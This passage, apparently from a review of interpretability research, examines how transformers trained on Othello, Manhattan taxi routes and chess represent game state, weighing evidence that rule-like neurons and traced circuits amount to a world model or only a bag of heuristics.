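But the guess can be wrong. The neuron fired in 44 of 50 games that included a move to A4. In 37 of those 44, B4 and C4 both belonged to the player who had just moved. In the other seven, at least one of them didn't, and later layers corrected the error by layer 4 (counting from 0). The neuron did not fire in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty. For B4, the study traced this to another neuron, which suppresses the first one unless B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. Three attention heads supply that information.

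The neuron contributes about 37% of the change in the reading of C4, and the move to A4 accounts for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change. The study only conjectures that the network builds the rest of the board from many similar rules.

The wider 2024 project behind this case study also examined how the network computes legal moves from the board. Across the board, 1,036 patterns of discs along a line can make a move legal. The project found 610 neurons that each detect one or more of these patterns for a particular move almost perfectly. Deleting such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. Deleting them in the last layer raised the associated move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves that would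 otherwise be too probable. The project's best guess was that the network has learned a "bag of heuristics", although it could not rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

It isn't clear that a compact algorithm and a collection of heuristics are alternatives. A compact program for finding legal moves would loop over the squares and directions and run the same check each time. A network that performs all the checks at once needs separate neurons for them, so the same algorithm would look like hundreds of unrelated rules. This network also couldn't update the board one move at a time because, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out, that would take as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. The A4 neuron is better evidence for heuristics than the pattern detectors are, because it sometimes gives the wrong answer. An exact algorithm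 run in parallel wouldn't need later layers to correct its mistakes.

There is also evidence of more general mechanisms. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites a 2025 post by Jim Maar, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which identified circuits that carry changes of ownership across time steps throughout the board. Separate local rules don't describe these circuits, so the network probably combines local rules with more general mechanisms.

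### How many neurons follow rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends the search for rules to whole layers by fitting a decision tree to each feed-forward neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether E2 is "mine", whether the latest move was to A4, or whether that move flipped D4. Each path that ends in a high activation becomes a rule of the form "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (this study numbers rows from 0).

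In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Some of the others may follow rules with too many conditions for these trees. For example, a rule for a line that traps three discs has five conditions: the empty square, the three opposing discs and the player's own disc.

The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Deleting the neurons or fixing them at their average activation sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. Unlike board edits, these tests provide evidence of what the network uses in ordinary games. They show that the network needs these neurons and that much of what the neurons contribute is a simple function of the board. However, the trees received the true board as input, so the replacement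 didn't test whether the network's own encoding supplies that information. Trees given probe readings instead of the true board predicted the neurons about equally well, which suggests that the encoding does supply it.

The researchers ran a narrower test of whether neurons matter only for the patterns they detect. For each square, they chose a diagonal pattern and a row or column pattern that make a move there legal. They deleted the neurons associated with one pattern and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern held, and in control positions where only the other one did.

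| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit, all 60 squares | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value, all 60 squares | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Probability falls below 1%, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Average fall in logit, 48 outer squares | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10%, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |
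| Probability falls below 1%, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The abstract describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger for matching patterns, but this depends on the measure. The ratio is about 10 for the strictest threshold on the outer squares, and only 2.2 for the logit on all squares. The researchers left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weak results there, so the higher figures may somewhat overstate the effect. Even on the outer squares, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its original probability, from which the researchers infer that other mechanisms also contribute. The test therefore supports a partial role for these neurons in ordinary predictions.

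### A street map in ordinary use

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the taxi network that Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained on random walks through Manhattan. At layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network also encodes the streets, they inserted the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn as input, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

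On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the map positions stored at earlier tokens made the taxi's current position harder to decode, but erasing the past moves did not. So this transformer carries its state forward from token to token, although it could recompute the position from the full list of moves. The network also has activation directions that encode the bearing of the destination. With these erased, it still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

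The network's compression score of 0.50 is poor evidence that its map is incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the network had encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The errors arose later, during long continuations, when the signal for the current intersection weakened and overlapping signals for other intersections made illegal turns more likely. Removing this interference eliminated 63% to 90% of the probability on illegal turns, depending on the type of failure. The low score does show that the network sometimes fails to track the state correctly over many steps.

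### Tracing a strong chess network

In small networks, tracing can explain a whole type of decision. Kniazev and Fijalkow report a complete circuit, built from local checks of the rules, for the most common kind of forced placement in Sudoku. Lin, Jin and colleagues tried something similar on a version of Leela Chess Zero in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). For every attention and feed-forward layer, they trained a sparse replacement that approximates the layer's output with a few active features. For each candidate move, they found the features whose removal changed the move's probability and linked those that affected one another.

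Their main example is a position where White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gave a pawn capture on g7. The checkmate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features carry information from d3 to h7, and cutting those connections lowered the move's probability to 23.4%. When the researchers subtracted twice each feature's contribution, the probability fell to 0.7%. This larger drop is weaker evidence that the network ordinarily uses these features, because subtracting a contribution twice reverses it instead of removing it, and may produce activations unlike those the network normally has. The smaller drop may understate the features' role if other features carry the same information.

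Removing White's pawn from g2 made the network much more likely to find the checkmate, and so did deleting a feature that detects the pawn.

| Move | Original position | Without the pawn on g2 | Pawn feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Comparing an internal intervention with a real change to the board is a strong check, and the two match very closely. We would expect this, since the network receives the board as input and the feature is in the first layer, so deleting the feature is almost the same as removing the pawn.

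Lin and colleagues attribute the network's hesitation to overestimating the need for defence, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Strongly changing a later feature related to queen exchanges raised the checkmate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, and making g7 look vulnerable to a rook lowered the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points. Deleting the pawn feature had raised the checkmate's probability by about 62 points, so most of the pawn's effect on the decision remains unexplained.

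Across many positions, the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two preferred moves overlapped by only 7% (shared features divided by all features in either set), and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network thus seems to assess moves largely in parallel, much as the Othello network checks separate lines. But some features have no clear interpretation, and the human descriptions of others cover only a small share of the cases where they are active. The method can identify important parts of a decision in a strong network, but it does not yet explain in general how the network chooses moves.

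### Whether local rules can make a world model

The definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doesn't specify how a network has to compute the board, so a network could meet it with one general procedure or with thousands of local rules.

Under this definition, it matters whether the network uses its rules to compute the board or to predict legal moves without it. The A4 neuron changes the representation of C4 that the probe reads, and later layers correct its mistakes there, so it is part of how the network computes the board. If an endgame shortcut derived the legal moves directly from the list of moves played, the causal clause would cover only part of the network's behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the Othello network as having a world model alongside "brittle heuristics".

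Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, contrasts such bags of heuristics with human-like internal models, and suggests judging a world model by which questions it should be able to answer and how easily. A Quanta Magazine article compares researchers looking for world models in language models to the blind men and the elephant, because they find only disconnected parts. That comparison fits a network whose heuristics stay disconnected, but not the Othello network's board, since a linear probe can read nearly every square and editing those readings changes the network's moves correctly.

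Mitchell's standard is harder to meet. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the Othello network with an internal model of the rules as well as the board, but the A4 neuron works for only one line, not for the same arrangement elsewhere. A person who understands trapping can apply it to any line, including one on a larger board. The network may instead have learned the rule's consequences separately for each part of this board. If so, it has a world model of the position but no general model of the rules, and its mistakes should be most common in positions where many local rules fail at once. Researchers could check this by comparing the network's illegal moves with the errors that the traced rules produce.
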